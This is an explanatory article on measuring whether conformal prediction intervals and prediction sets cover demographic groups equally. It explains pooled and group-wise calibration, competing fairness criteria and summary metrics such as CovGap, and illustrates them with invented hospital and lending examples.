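# How to measure whether prediction intervals and prediction sets cover demographic groups equally

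## What a prediction set promises and why groups can be covered unequally

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain an unknown outcome with a stated probability. For example, a hospital planning its beds might use a statistical model that forecasts a 5-day stay for a newly admitted patient, with a 90% prediction interval of about 1.6 to 8.4 days. When the outcome is a category, the model gives a list instead of a range. An app that identifies skin conditions from photographs might list eczema and psoriasis, and over many patients such lists should include the true condition 90% of the time. The term "prediction set" refers to both intervals and lists.

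Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) explain the difference in *pintervals*, a paper on software for building prediction intervals. A confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average hospital stay of all patients, while a prediction interval concerns the next observation. Even a hospital that knew the average stay exactly would need wide prediction intervals, because the length of stay varies from patient to patient.

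The 90% is an average over everyone. Intervals that contain the true length of stay for 90% of all patients may contain it for 91.5% of younger patients and only 84% of older ones, and a nurse planning for an older patient cannot tell this from the interval. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equal coverage across protected groups as a way to support equitable treatment. In their view, intervals should be equally reliable for every group because decision makers use them to judge how far to trust a prediction.

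### Coverage for everyone, for a group, for one kind of person

X is the information the model uses about a person (age, diagnosis, test results), Y is the true outcome and G is the person's group. The coverage indicator Z equals 1 if Y lies in the person's prediction set and 0 if it does not. With the interval above, Z is 1 for a patient who goes home after 8 days and 0 for patients who stay 9 or 40 days, because Z does not measure the size of the miss.

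Averaging Z over wider or narrower classes of people gives coverage at different levels of detail:

- Marginal coverage, P(Z = 1), is the probability of coverage over the whole population.
- Group coverage, P(Z = 1 | G = g), is the probability of coverage among the members of group g.
- Coverage at a single feature value, P(Z = 1 | X = x), is the probability of coverage among people whose recorded features are all exactly x.

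The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the coverage the model's builder asked for. When α = 0.1, it is 90%. A group's deviation from nominal is its coverage minus the nominal level, and a negative deviation means under-coverage.

Marginal coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by each group's share of the population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses this identity to explain that a marginal guarantee is weak protection for any one group because it constrains only the weighted average, not each group's coverage.

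### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to set the size of prediction sets. Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, takes four steps, illustrated here with an invented hospital.

1. Train the model. The hospital fits a model that forecasts length of stay from the admission record, using one part of its data.
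2. Compute scores on the calibration set. A score is a number saying how badly a candidate outcome fits the model's prediction. For a length of stay the usual choice is the absolute error, the distance in days between the outcome and the forecast. The hospital computes it for n patients whom it kept out of training.
3. Choose the threshold. The hospital sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 calibration patients and α = 0.1 the product is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest error. Suppose that this is 3.44 days.
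4. Form the set. For a new patient, every candidate outcome with a score at or below the threshold enters the set. Here that means every stay within 3.44 days of the forecast, so a forecast of 5 days gives the interval from 1.56 to 8.44.

For classification, only the score changes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses one minus the probability the model gives the label. If the skin app's threshold is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. When the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis and 0.10 for ringworm, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If the patient has ringworm, this counts as a miss.

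*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using prediction sets that can contain neither label, one label or both. If a patient's predicted risk of death is 50%, both labels have a score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 admits both and a threshold of 0.4 admits neither. A set with both labels always contains the true outcome, and an empty set never does.

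The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration people and the new person is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so does random sampling without replacement from a finite list. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501 scores (the 500 calibration scores plus the patient's own). The patient is covered if that rank is 451 or lower, which has probability 451/501, or 90.02%. Using the 450th score, the plain 90th percentile of the 500, would give only 450/501, or 89.8%, which is why the formula uses n+1. In general, marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, and without tied scores it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

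This argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, which raise the threshold and widen the intervals enough to maintain coverage. The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients, so the threshold from any one calibration set can cover somewhat more or less than 90% of new patients. The argument fails if the calibration patients and new patients are not exchangeable, for instance when the hospital sells its model to another hospital with different patients.

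Many prediction intervals come from other methods. Randahl and colleagues list parametric intervals, which assume a particular distribution for the errors, along with bootstrap, quantile regression and Bayesian intervals. Quantile regression, for example, directly estimates the values below which 5% and 95% of outcomes should fall for people with given features. About 90% of outcomes should fall between them, but Romano and colleagues point out that there is no finite-sample guarantee of this. An auditor can check intervals from all these methods in the same way. Computing Z requires only a prediction set and a true outcome for each person, and computing group coverage also requires a group label, so an auditor can check a vendor's intervals without seeing the model.

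### Why one threshold covers groups unequally

Pooled calibration uses all the calibration data to choose a single threshold. A person's prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when that outcome's score is at or below the threshold, so a group's coverage is the share of its members whose true outcomes meet this condition. If one group's scores tend to be higher than another's near the threshold, its coverage will be lower.

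Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients are under 75 and 20% are 75 or older. In both groups, the forecasts are right on average and the errors follow a bell curve, but the curve is about a fifth wider for the older patients, whose recoveries are harder to predict.

| | Under 75 | 75 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Standard deviation of forecast errors | 2.00 days | 2.45 days | – |
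| Coverage at the pooled threshold of 3.44 days | 91.5% | 84% | 90% |
| Deviation from nominal | +1.5 points | −6 points | 0 |
| Share × deviation | +1.2 points | −1.2 points | 0 |
| Threshold that would cover 90% of the group | 3.29 days | 4.03 days | – |

Average coverage is the 90% the hospital asked for (0.8 × 91.5% + 0.2 × 84% = 90%). Among 10,000 patients, the intervals miss the expected 1,000, made up of 680 of the 8,000 younger patients and 320 of the 2,000 older ones. An older patient is therefore nearly twice as likely to get an interval that misses the true value. The pooled threshold lies between the thresholds the two groups would need separately, so it is slightly too high for the younger patients and much too low for the older ones.

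The two entries of 1.2 points cancel, and they have to. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, call this a conservation law. Write p(g) for group g's share of the population and d(g) for its deviation from nominal under the pooled threshold. If the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, then

Σ p(g) · d(g) = 0,

where the sum runs over all groups. The proof is short. The weighted average of the group coverages is the share of the whole population with scores at or below the threshold, and pooled calibration chooses the threshold to make that share 1 − α. Subtracting 1 − α from both sides gives the law. It describes the ideal threshold, the one that an unlimited calibration set would yield; with a finite calibration set it holds approximately.

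When two groups average out to the target coverage, the larger group's over-coverage times its share of the population equals the smaller group's under-coverage times its share. The smaller group's coverage can therefore be far below the target while the larger group's is only slightly above it. If a group making up 2% of the population had coverage of 50%, the other 98% would need only 90.8% to keep the average at 90%. A threshold with 90% marginal coverage could even miss every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, if it covered everyone else. Checking marginal coverage would not reveal the disparity in either case.

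Ties can push the sum of the weighted deviations above zero, but not below it. A model that outputs only a few distinct probabilities gives many people the same score, so the lowest threshold that reaches 90% coverage may cover 93%. The weighted deviations then add up to +3 points, and every group could be over-covered at once. Gao and colleagues show that breaking ties at random brings the sum back to zero. For intervals that do not come from conformal calibration, the sum equals the marginal deviation, which can be positive or negative. If Bayesian intervals with a nominal level of 90% cover 87% of the population, the sum is −3 points, and no group has to be over-covered.

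The law determines how the deviations balance, but not how large they are. Their size depends on how far apart the groups' own thresholds are and how many people have scores in between. The older patients need a threshold of 4.03 days but get 3.44, and the 6% of them whose errors fall between those figures account for their 6 points of under-coverage. Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the score distributions, the spread of the deviations across groups is at least the spread of the groups' own thresholds multiplied by a factor that reflects how densely scores lie between those thresholds. More calibration data will not remove such a gap, because it exists in the population.

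Scores can differ between groups because outcomes vary more in one group than in another. Romano and colleagues also mention models that fit the larger group best because it supplied most of the training data, and features that carry more information about one group than about another. A model's forecasts can also be too high for one group and too low for the other, as theirs were when predicting how much non-white and white Americans use medical services.

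Comparing groups' average errors can miss unequal coverage, because coverage at 90% depends on the upper end of the score distribution. If every forecast in one group is off by 2 days, while in another group four forecasts in five are off by 1 day and the fifth is off by 6, the average error is 2 days in both. A threshold of 3 days covers everyone in the first group but only 80% of the second. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's disease, traces under-coverage in pooled intervals to this pattern, in which a subgroup's errors have a heavier tail than the population's. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), one pooled threshold at a nominal 90% gave coverages from 86.7% to 92.3% across 12 groups defined by race and education.

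The choice of score also affects how equally groups are covered. The absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same length. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty in each case, so that harder cases get longer intervals from the same threshold. If that estimate is good, the groups' score distributions move closer together and much of the coverage difference may disappear. For classification, Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used above tends to under-cover hard subgroups and over-cover easy ones, and they suggest a score built from the probabilities of all the labels as a remedy. Neither alternative guarantees coverage for any particular group.

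### Group-wise calibration and the limit of finer guarantees

In group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, the hospital sorts its calibration patients by group and runs step 3 separately in each, so a new patient gets their own group's threshold. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable within each group. If no scores are tied, a group's coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration patients in that group. In the example, the older patients' intervals would extend about 4.03 days either side of the forecast and the younger patients' about 3.29, so the difference between the groups would now appear in interval length.

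The method works less well for small groups. With 100 older patients in the calibration set, the threshold is the 91st smallest of their errors, and coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. With 5, the threshold would be the 6th smallest of 5 errors, which does not exist. The standard solution is to use an infinite threshold, but the interval then covers every possible stay and is useless. At a nominal level of 90%, this happens to any group with fewer than 9 calibration members. Some implementations use the largest available score instead. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* gives the resulting coverage as n/(n+1) for a group with n calibration members, which is 83% for 5 patients.

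An audit is still needed after group-wise calibration. The method requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the prediction, and Romano et al. note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use protected attributes. It also gives no coverage guarantee for groups that were not calibrated separately, such as older women when the hospital calibrated by age alone. You et al. add that separate thresholds cannot keep a group's error distribution stable when the model moves to a new site.

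Without assumptions about the data, a method generally cannot guarantee coverage at every feature value, which would also guarantee it for every group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when features are continuous, any method with this guarantee for all possible distributions would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length. Outcomes could behave quite differently at an exact combination of age, weight and blood pressure that no earlier patient had, and the method would have to allow for any outcome there. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the result to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. Auditors face the same obstacle, since a feature value that occurs once in the data supplies a single Z, a 0 or a 1, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Audits therefore measure coverage by group, because groups have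 many members.

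## Deciding which coverage gap to measure

An auditor can compare coverage between groups in several ways, which can give different results. At the hospital with one pooled threshold, coverage for patients aged 75 and over is 6 points below the nominal level and 7.5 points below coverage for younger patients. Other predictors have no gap by one definition and a large gap by another. The auditor should choose the definition before looking at any data, because someone who calculates several gaps first can report whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

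### The nominal level or another group

Romano and colleagues use the term equalized coverage for the goal that intervals should have the same coverage in every protected group. Their formal condition is

P(Z = 1 | G = g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g.

This condition sets only a minimum for each group's coverage. At α = 0.1, intervals that cover 90% of men and 99% of women satisfy it despite the 9-point gap. Intervals that contain every possible number also satisfy it, as Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) point out in *HappyMap*. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the condition permits unequal coverage, and they rely on the upper bound on coverage that group-wise calibration provides to limit the difference. If every group has 99 calibration members and no scores are tied, each group's coverage lies between 90% and 91%, so groups can differ by at most 1 point. Other methods may not provide such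 an upper bound.

Lemma 1 in the 2019 preprint has a misprint, with α in both of its bounds where the proof needs 1 − α. Read literally, the lemma would guarantee only 10% coverage for a 90% interval. The theorem that depends on it has the correct bounds.

Some later work defines "equalized coverage" more strictly. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) requires every group's coverage to equal the population's, which must itself be at least 1 − α. A vendor that claims "equalized coverage" could therefore mean either that every group's coverage meets a minimum or that all groups have the same coverage.

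The main reason to compare each group's coverage with the nominal level is that users rely on that level. A nurse who sees 90% intervals plans for one in ten to miss the true value, whatever the miss rate among other patients. If coverage is 80% in both groups, the between-group gap is zero, but the intervals miss twice as often as the nurse plans for.

The between-group gap is more informative than the deviations when coverage is off for every group. Suppose that intervals with a nominal level of 90% cover 84% of one group and 83% of another. The 1-point gap indicates that most of the trouble is common to both groups and that the vendor should recalibrate for everybody, whereas the deviations of −6 and −7 points could be mistaken for two separate group problems. The gap also suits the question of whether an organisation treats two groups alike. It makes sense to record the deviation for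 every group even if the gap is the main result, because an auditor can calculate the gap from the deviations but cannot recover them from the gap.

### The predictor in use or the procedure behind it

Like the marginal guarantee, Romano and colleagues' condition averages over calibration sets as well as new people. Zhou and Sesia (2024) define coverage the same way in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*. Coverage in this sense is how often the procedure's intervals would contain the truth if the hospital kept drawing new calibration patients and setting new thresholds.

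The hospital computes patients' intervals from a fixed threshold until it recalibrates. If it calibrates each group separately and has 100 calibration patients from a group, the intervals could easily cover 87% or 93% of that group.

Averaging coverage over calibration samples can hide a gap that every fitted predictor has. Suppose half of all calibration samples produce a predictor that covers 86% of women and 94% of men, and the other half produce the reverse. The procedure then covers 90% of each group on average, but whichever predictor the hospital ends up with has a gap of 8 percentage points.

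Researchers comparing calibration methods usually want each group's average coverage over many random splits of the data. When Romano and colleagues tested pooled calibration on predictions of medical use, coverage averaged 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people over 40 random splits. These averages are evidence about pooled calibration on data of this kind, but they do not give the coverage of the predictor from any one split.

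A regulator or patient needs to know the coverage of the predictor in use. To measure it, the auditor keeps the predictor fixed and computes Z for each person in an audit set. If the vendor recalibrates every month, the auditor should record which threshold produced each interval, because pooling the months would average over thresholds again.

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this type that treats the predictor as a black box, but its bounds on coverage at a given threshold are too narrow for this purpose. If k of n people are covered, the bounds on true coverage are k/(n+1) and (k+1)/(n+1), which ignore chance variation in who is sampled. If true coverage is 80%, a sample of 10 people has an 11% chance of containing no misses, and the bounds would then be 91% and 100%. An ordinary confidence interval accounts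 for this variation.

### Coverage among people with the same outcome

Group coverage averages over people with very different outcomes. Forecasts tend to lie closer to the middle of the range than the outcomes do, so intervals often miss extreme outcomes more than ordinary ones, and they may do so more in one group than in another. Suppose that an auditor checks 90% intervals for the incomes of 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

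| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Low earners covered | 170 of 200 (85%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Other earners covered | 730 of 800 (91%) | 780 of 800 (97.5%) |
| Everyone covered | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Men and women have equal coverage overall, but the intervals miss the true incomes of 80 low-earning women and only 30 low-earning men. If those incomes fell below their intervals, a welfare office that used the intervals to find people entitled to support would overlook many more women than men.

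Wang and colleagues propose equal opportunity of coverage to deal with such cases. The name comes from equal opportunity, a fairness criterion for classifiers that compares groups among people with the same true outcome. The condition is

P(Z = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = P(Z = 1 | Y = y) for every group g and outcome y,

together with marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. Coverage can still differ between outcomes. Intervals that cover 70% of low earners and 95% of other people satisfy the first part, provided that the figures are the same for men and women.

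The pattern in the table also occurs in real data. Wang and colleagues calibrated intervals separately for men and women in Adult, a standard dataset of American incomes, and coverage was 90.0% for both. They then sorted people by salary into ten equal bins. In the lowest bin, the intervals covered about 65% of men and 55% of women.

Binning is necessary because few people have exactly the same salary. Wide bins mix people with different outcomes, while narrow bins contain few people. With 20 bins, the coverage gap between men and women averaged 5.0 points, although their overall coverage differed by only 0.01 points.

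The argument for conditioning on group alone is that nobody knows the outcome when the interval is needed. A nurse can see that a patient is 80 but not that the patient will stay for three weeks, so the nurse can use coverage among older patients but not coverage among long stays. Coverage among older patients can be poor even when equal opportunity of coverage holds. Suppose that the intervals cover 95% of short stays and 75% of long stays in both age groups, so the condition holds exactly. If 15% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have long stays, coverage is 92% for the younger group and 87% for the older group. The breakdown by outcome shows that this gap arises because older patients have long stays more often, but their intervals are still less reliable.

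Wang and colleagues recommend their criterion when decisions concern people with a particular outcome, such as a low salary. They also state a theorem that both criteria cannot hold if outcomes differ between groups and coverage differs between outcomes. This is true when the outcome has only two values, but not when it has three. Suppose that coverage is 80%, 90% and 100% at three income levels, in both groups. One group has a third of its members at each level, and the other has 40%, 20% and 40%. Both groups have overall coverage of 90%, so both criteria hold. Such a balance would be a coincidence in practice, so an auditor should expect the criteria to conflict. The auditor can measure both, as long as the plan names the main one.

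### Whether a favourable label enters the set

When a prediction set contains labels, whether it includes a particular label may matter more to people than whether it includes the true one. Vadlamani and colleagues adapt several fairness criteria for classifiers to prediction sets. They designate some labels as advantaged, such as loan approval, and compare how often each of these labels appears in the sets for different groups. They allow the rates to differ by at most a tolerance c.

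For example, a lender's model puts either "repays" or "defaults" in each applicant's set. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 850 people repay and 150 default. The set contains "repays" for 820 of those who repay and 70 of those who default. In group B, 550 people repay and 450 default. The set contains "repays" for 480 of those who repay and 30 of those who default.

| Quantity compared | Group A | Group B |
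|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the true label is in the set | 90% | 90% |
| Demographic parity: "repays" is in the set, among all applicants | 89% | 51% |
| Equal opportunity: "repays" is in the set, among those who repay | 96% | 87% |
| Predictive equality: "repays" is in the set, among those who default | 47% | 7% |
| Predictive parity: the applicant repays, among those with "repays" in the set | 92% | 94% |

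A lender that accepted everyone whose set contained "repays" would accept 89% of group A and 51% of group B, although coverage is equal. Of the four fairness criteria, only equal opportunity compares how often sets contain the true outcome, and only among people who repay. For that outcome, it matches Wang and colleagues' condition. Demographic parity also counts people who don't repay. A perfect predictor would violate it here because 85% of group A and 55% of group B repay.

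The term "coverage gap" can mislead. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to data held by separate institutions. It uses the term for the difference between groups in how often a label enters the set, although it states that it does not aim to equalize coverage in Romano and colleagues' sense. Before comparing a published gap with their own, auditors should check whether it concerns the true outcome or a fixed label.

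These gaps can be large even when a predictor's marginal coverage is satisfactory. Vadlamani and colleagues built an ordinary conformal predictor, with a 90% coverage target, to predict income brackets in American survey data that included nine racial groups. They assessed it by the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment regulation under which one group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times another's. The worst ratio was 0.397. Their method raised it to 0.797 but increased the average set size from 2.2 labels to 2.7.

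Coverage of the true label is the better measure if people use the sets to judge how uncertain a prediction is. If having a particular label in the set triggers a benefit, such as an interview or a loan offer, the auditor should also measure how often each group's sets include that label.

### Misses above and below the interval

An interval misses when the outcome falls above or below it. For an interval from L to U, the upper miss rate in group g is P(Y > U | G = g) and the lower miss rate is P(Y < L | G = g). The two rates add up to one minus the group's coverage.

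Equal coverage can hide forecast errors that run in opposite directions for two groups. Suppose a hospital's forecasts are 0.65 days too long for younger patients and 0.65 days too short for older ones. The errors in each group are normally distributed around that group's bias with a standard deviation of 2 days, and every interval extends 3.46 days on either side of the forecast.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
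|---|---|---|
| Stay shorter than the interval | 8% | 2% |
| Stay within the interval | 90% | 90% |
| Stay longer than the interval | 2% | 8% |

Older patients are four times as likely to need a bed for longer than the hospital planned. In Romano and colleagues' medical data, forecasts also tended to err in different directions for white and non-white people. The forecast was at least as high as actual use for 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people.

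*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) gives examples where the direction of a miss matters. An investor fears losses below the interval more than gains above it, and doctors treating patients with high blood pressure after surgery worry most about dangerous spikes. The paper's method sets a separate limit on the miss rate at each end, with the two limits adding up to α. Romano and colleagues did something similar within groups, allowing 5% of outcomes to fall beyond each end. Controlling the ends separately loosens the upper bound on group coverage, which may exceed 1 − α by 2/(n+1) instead of 1/(n+1).

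Many 90% intervals do not guarantee a 5% miss rate at each end. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (2026) reports lower and upper miss rates beside coverage, and notes that for some common methods these rates only describe where the misses fell. One of its procedures shortens the interval by concentrating misses above it. An auditor should therefore check whether the method guarantees 5% at each end before treating that rate as a target. If it does not, comparing each miss rate between groups is safer.

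Separating the directions leaves fewer misses for estimating each rate. Among 200 people with 90% coverage, an auditor expects 20 misses in total but perhaps only 10 in each direction. If misses in both directions do similar harm, total coverage is the better main measure. Misses have no direction when a prediction set contains unordered labels, such as skin conditions.

### Groups, tolerance and harm

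An auditor who picks groups after seeing their coverage tends to pick groups whose coverage is low by chance in that sample. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* avoids this by naming one high-risk group for each of eight attributes in advance, including people aged 80 and over and people with at most 12 years of education. Sex had no obvious high-risk group, so the study chose men by convention.

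The study also shows why each group needs its own result. Averaged across demographic groups, coverage matched the nominal level, with a deficit of 0.0 points. But it was about 5 points too low for the oldest people and up to 9 points too low for those with little education. Higher coverage in other groups cancelled out these deficits in the average.

Measuring coverage for one attribute at a time can miss gaps between groups defined by several attributes. Suppose that older women, older men, younger women and younger men each make up a quarter of the population. If coverage is 82% for older women and younger men and 98% for the other two groups, coverage is exactly 90% for women, men, older people and younger people overall.

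Zhou and Sesia define a version of equalized coverage that requires the minimum coverage for every combination of the sensitive attributes. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands give 40 groups, so an audit of 10,000 people would have 250 per group on average and far fewer in the rarest. Vadlamani and colleagues had this problem when they split about 2,200 calibration users of a Slovak social network by region, gender and label, which left fewer than a few hundred in each part. A practical compromise is to name all the single attributes and only those intersections where there is a specific reason for concern, such as a history of poor data or outcomes that are harder to predict.

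The plan also needs a tolerance for the coverage gap, since coverage is almost never exactly equal across groups. Sometimes a regulator sets it. Otherwise, it should be based on how many extra misses per hundred people would change a decision about deploying the predictor. The four-fifths rule is a poor guide because it concerns selection rates. Applied to coverage, it would accept 72% in one group and 90% in another, even though their miss rates would be 28% and 10%.

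The audit also needs enough cases in each group for the tolerance to be meaningful. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* flags groups whose coverage falls more than 1 percentage point below the nominal level. One of its groups, people with more severe dementia, had only 40 test visits, so each visit accounted for 2.5 percentage points of coverage. At a nominal level of 90%, four misses were expected, and a fifth was enough to flag the group.

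Some definitions let coverage deviate more for small groups. Deng and colleagues multiply the size of a group's deviation by its share of the population and limit the product. With a limit of 0.01, a group making up half the population may deviate by 2 percentage points, and a group making up 5% may deviate by 20. If the purpose is to protect minorities, the same limit should apply to every group's unweighted deviation.

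Whether over-coverage counts as a failure depends on whom it harms. At the hospital with the pooled threshold, the younger patients' intervals extend only 0.15 days too far on each side, which hardly matters. Under-coverage of the older patients can leave them without a bed or send them home too early, and it can delay the next patient. A tolerance that limits only under-coverage would suit this use.

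Over-coverage can do more damage when a lender requires the lower end of an applicant's income interval to be at least $30,000. An applicant with a forecast of $40,000 passes if the interval extends $8,000 on either side and fails if it extends $12,000. If one group's intervals are wider than 90% coverage requires, the lender will turn away members it would otherwise accept. In that case, the tolerance should apply in both directions, and the auditor should also record set size. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Procedure* that set size tracks equal benefit better than coverage does.

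## Summary metrics for coverage differences across named groups

An audit gives one coverage figure per group, but a regulator comparing ten hospitals may want one number for each hospital. Several metrics reduce the group coverages to a single number, and they can rank the same predictors in different orders. Consider an invented audit of 90% intervals for length of hospital stay, covering 4,000 patients in four demographic groups:

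| Group | Patients | Covered | Coverage | Deviation from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,184 | 91.0% | +1.0 points |
| B | 1,000 | 890 | 89.0% | −1.0 points |
| C | 450 | 392 | 87.1% | −2.9 points |
| D | 150 | 129 | 86.0% | −4.0 points |
| All | 4,000 | 3,595 | 89.9% | −0.1 points |

The metrics below describe these 4,000 patients, and another sample would give somewhat different values. In the formulas, K is the number of groups, n(g) is the number of people in group g, n is the total number of people, and c(g) is the coverage of group g.

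### Signed deviations, the worst group and the largest gap

The signed deviation from nominal coverage, d(g) = c(g) − (1 − α), gives the size and direction of each group's error. It has one value per group rather than a single summary value. Averaging it over patients gives only the marginal deviation, which here is −0.1 points because over-coverage in group A almost cancels under-coverage in the other three.

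Worst-group coverage is the smallest c(g), which is 86% here. Angelopoulos and Bates call it the feature-stratified coverage metric. A group of 150 patients counts as much as a group of 2,400, and over-coverage in other groups does not offset low coverage in the worst one. The drawback is that the metric depends on only one group. If coverage in B and C also fell to 86%, worst-group coverage would not change, even though the number of patients in groups with 86% coverage would rise from 150 to 1,600.

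The max–min gap is the largest c(g) minus the smallest, or 0.910 − 0.860 = 0.050. It does not depend on group sizes or, like any between-group gap, on the nominal level, so over-coverage can widen it. If A's coverage rose to 0.950 and nothing else changed, the gap would grow to 0.090 although no group was worse off.

When a study repeats its experiment, the max–min gap also depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging over the repeats. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* predicted how Americans expect AI to affect them, using 100 random splits of the data and 12 groups. Its main fairness measure, the average of the gaps within each split, was 13.5 points for pooled calibration and 14.7 for group-wise calibration, so pooled calibration looks slightly fairer. But if each group's coverage is averaged over the splits first, the gap is 5.6 points for pooled calibration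 and 3.8 for group-wise calibration.

The first calculation gives larger gaps because small groups' coverages vary a lot from split to split, and in nearly every split at least one group's coverage is low by chance. Averaging each group's coverage across splits first removes most of this variation. The larger gaps are closer to what an audit of a single fitted predictor would find.

### Average deviations

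CovGap, short for coverage gap, is the average absolute deviation across groups:

CovGap = (1/K) · Σ |d(g)|

For the hospital, the average distance between a group's coverage and the nominal level is (1.0 + 1.0 + 2.9 + 4.0)/4, or about 2.2 points. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) defines this metric for a classifier's labels instead of groups of people, and multiplies the result by 100. Other papers leave it as a proportion, so published values of 2.2 and 0.022 can mean the same thing.

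Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, add a version that weights each group by its size:

WCovGap = Σ (n(g)/n) · |d(g)|

WCovGap, which measures how far coverage is from nominal, on average, in the group of a randomly chosen patient, is about 1.3 points for the hospital. Group D accounts for 45% of the hospital's CovGap but only 11% of its WCovGap. The two metrics differ more in an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, where the sets always cover the 90% of people in one group and never cover the other 10%. CovGap is 50 points in that example, and WCovGap is 18.

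*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) considers the same choice of weights for an app that identifies plants. The app's training data include thousands of photographs of common species but only a few of rare ones, which include most of the threatened species. Marginal coverage therefore depends mainly on common plants. Ding and colleagues propose macro-coverage, which averages coverage across species with equal weight. They accept that this average can stay high while a few species have poor coverage. Macro-coverage for the hospital's four groups is 88.3%, compared with a marginal coverage of 89.9%.

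Weights can also reflect how much a miss matters. Ding and colleagues allow any weights that add up to one, and *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proves coverage guarantees for unequally weighted averages over chosen groupings of labels. An auditor could give more weight to patients whom a bad forecast would harm most.

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative deviations from cancelling, but it also removes their direction. If the four groups had coverages of 89%, 91%, 92.9% and 94%, both averages would stay the same, although three of the groups would be over-covered instead of under-covered. The group averages in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* give similar CovGap values for pooled calibration (1.4 points) and group-wise calibration (1.2 points), but under-coverage accounts for 39% of the pooled figure and only 3% of the group-wise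 one. Group-wise calibration raised the lowest group average from 86.7% to 89.7%.

The solution is to report under-coverage and over-coverage separately. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) does this for overall coverage because the combined figure can hide under-coverage. An auditor can do the same across groups by adding up the negative and positive deviations separately. The hospital's CovGap then consists of 1.97 points of under-coverage and 0.25 points of over-coverage. The split is less informative for WCovGap after pooled calibration, because the weighted deviations nearly cancel, so the two parts are always about equal (0.7 and 0.6 points here).

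### Variance across groups

The between-group variance measures how widely the coverages are spread around their own average:

Variance = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (c(g) − c̄)²

Here c̄, the unweighted average of the group coverages, is 88.3%. The variance, 0.00048, is hard to interpret, so it is better to report its square root, the standard deviation, which is 2.2 points. CovGap is also 2.2 points here, but this is a coincidence. If every group had 80% coverage, the standard deviation would be zero and CovGap would be 10 points.

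The variance of coverage across groups gives small groups the same weight as large ones. Squaring gives extra influence to groups far from the average, and a group above the average raises the variance as much as one equally far below it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found no fairness papers or software that used the variance to summarise differences between groups. They recommend it because sampling error biases such summaries upwards, and the variance is the one they could derive a simple correction for.

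### What happens when a group is split in two

Two auditors can divide the same patients differently, for example by treating a broad ethnic category as one group or two. The table below shows how each metric changes after three possible splits. In the first, A becomes two groups of 1,200, both with 91% coverage. In the second, D becomes groups of 100 and 50, both with 86%. In the third, B becomes two groups of 500, one with 93% coverage and the other with 85%.

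| Metric | Original groups | A split (91%, 91%) | D split (86%, 86%) | B split (93%, 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group coverage | 86% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Max–min gap | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 8.0 points |
| CovGap | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
| WCovGap | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |

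Splitting A or D changes nobody's interval and reveals no new difference in coverage, but CovGap falls in one case and rises in the other because the split group now counts twice. A vendor could lower its CovGap by dividing a well-covered group into many parts. The standard deviation has the same weakness, though the changes here are small.

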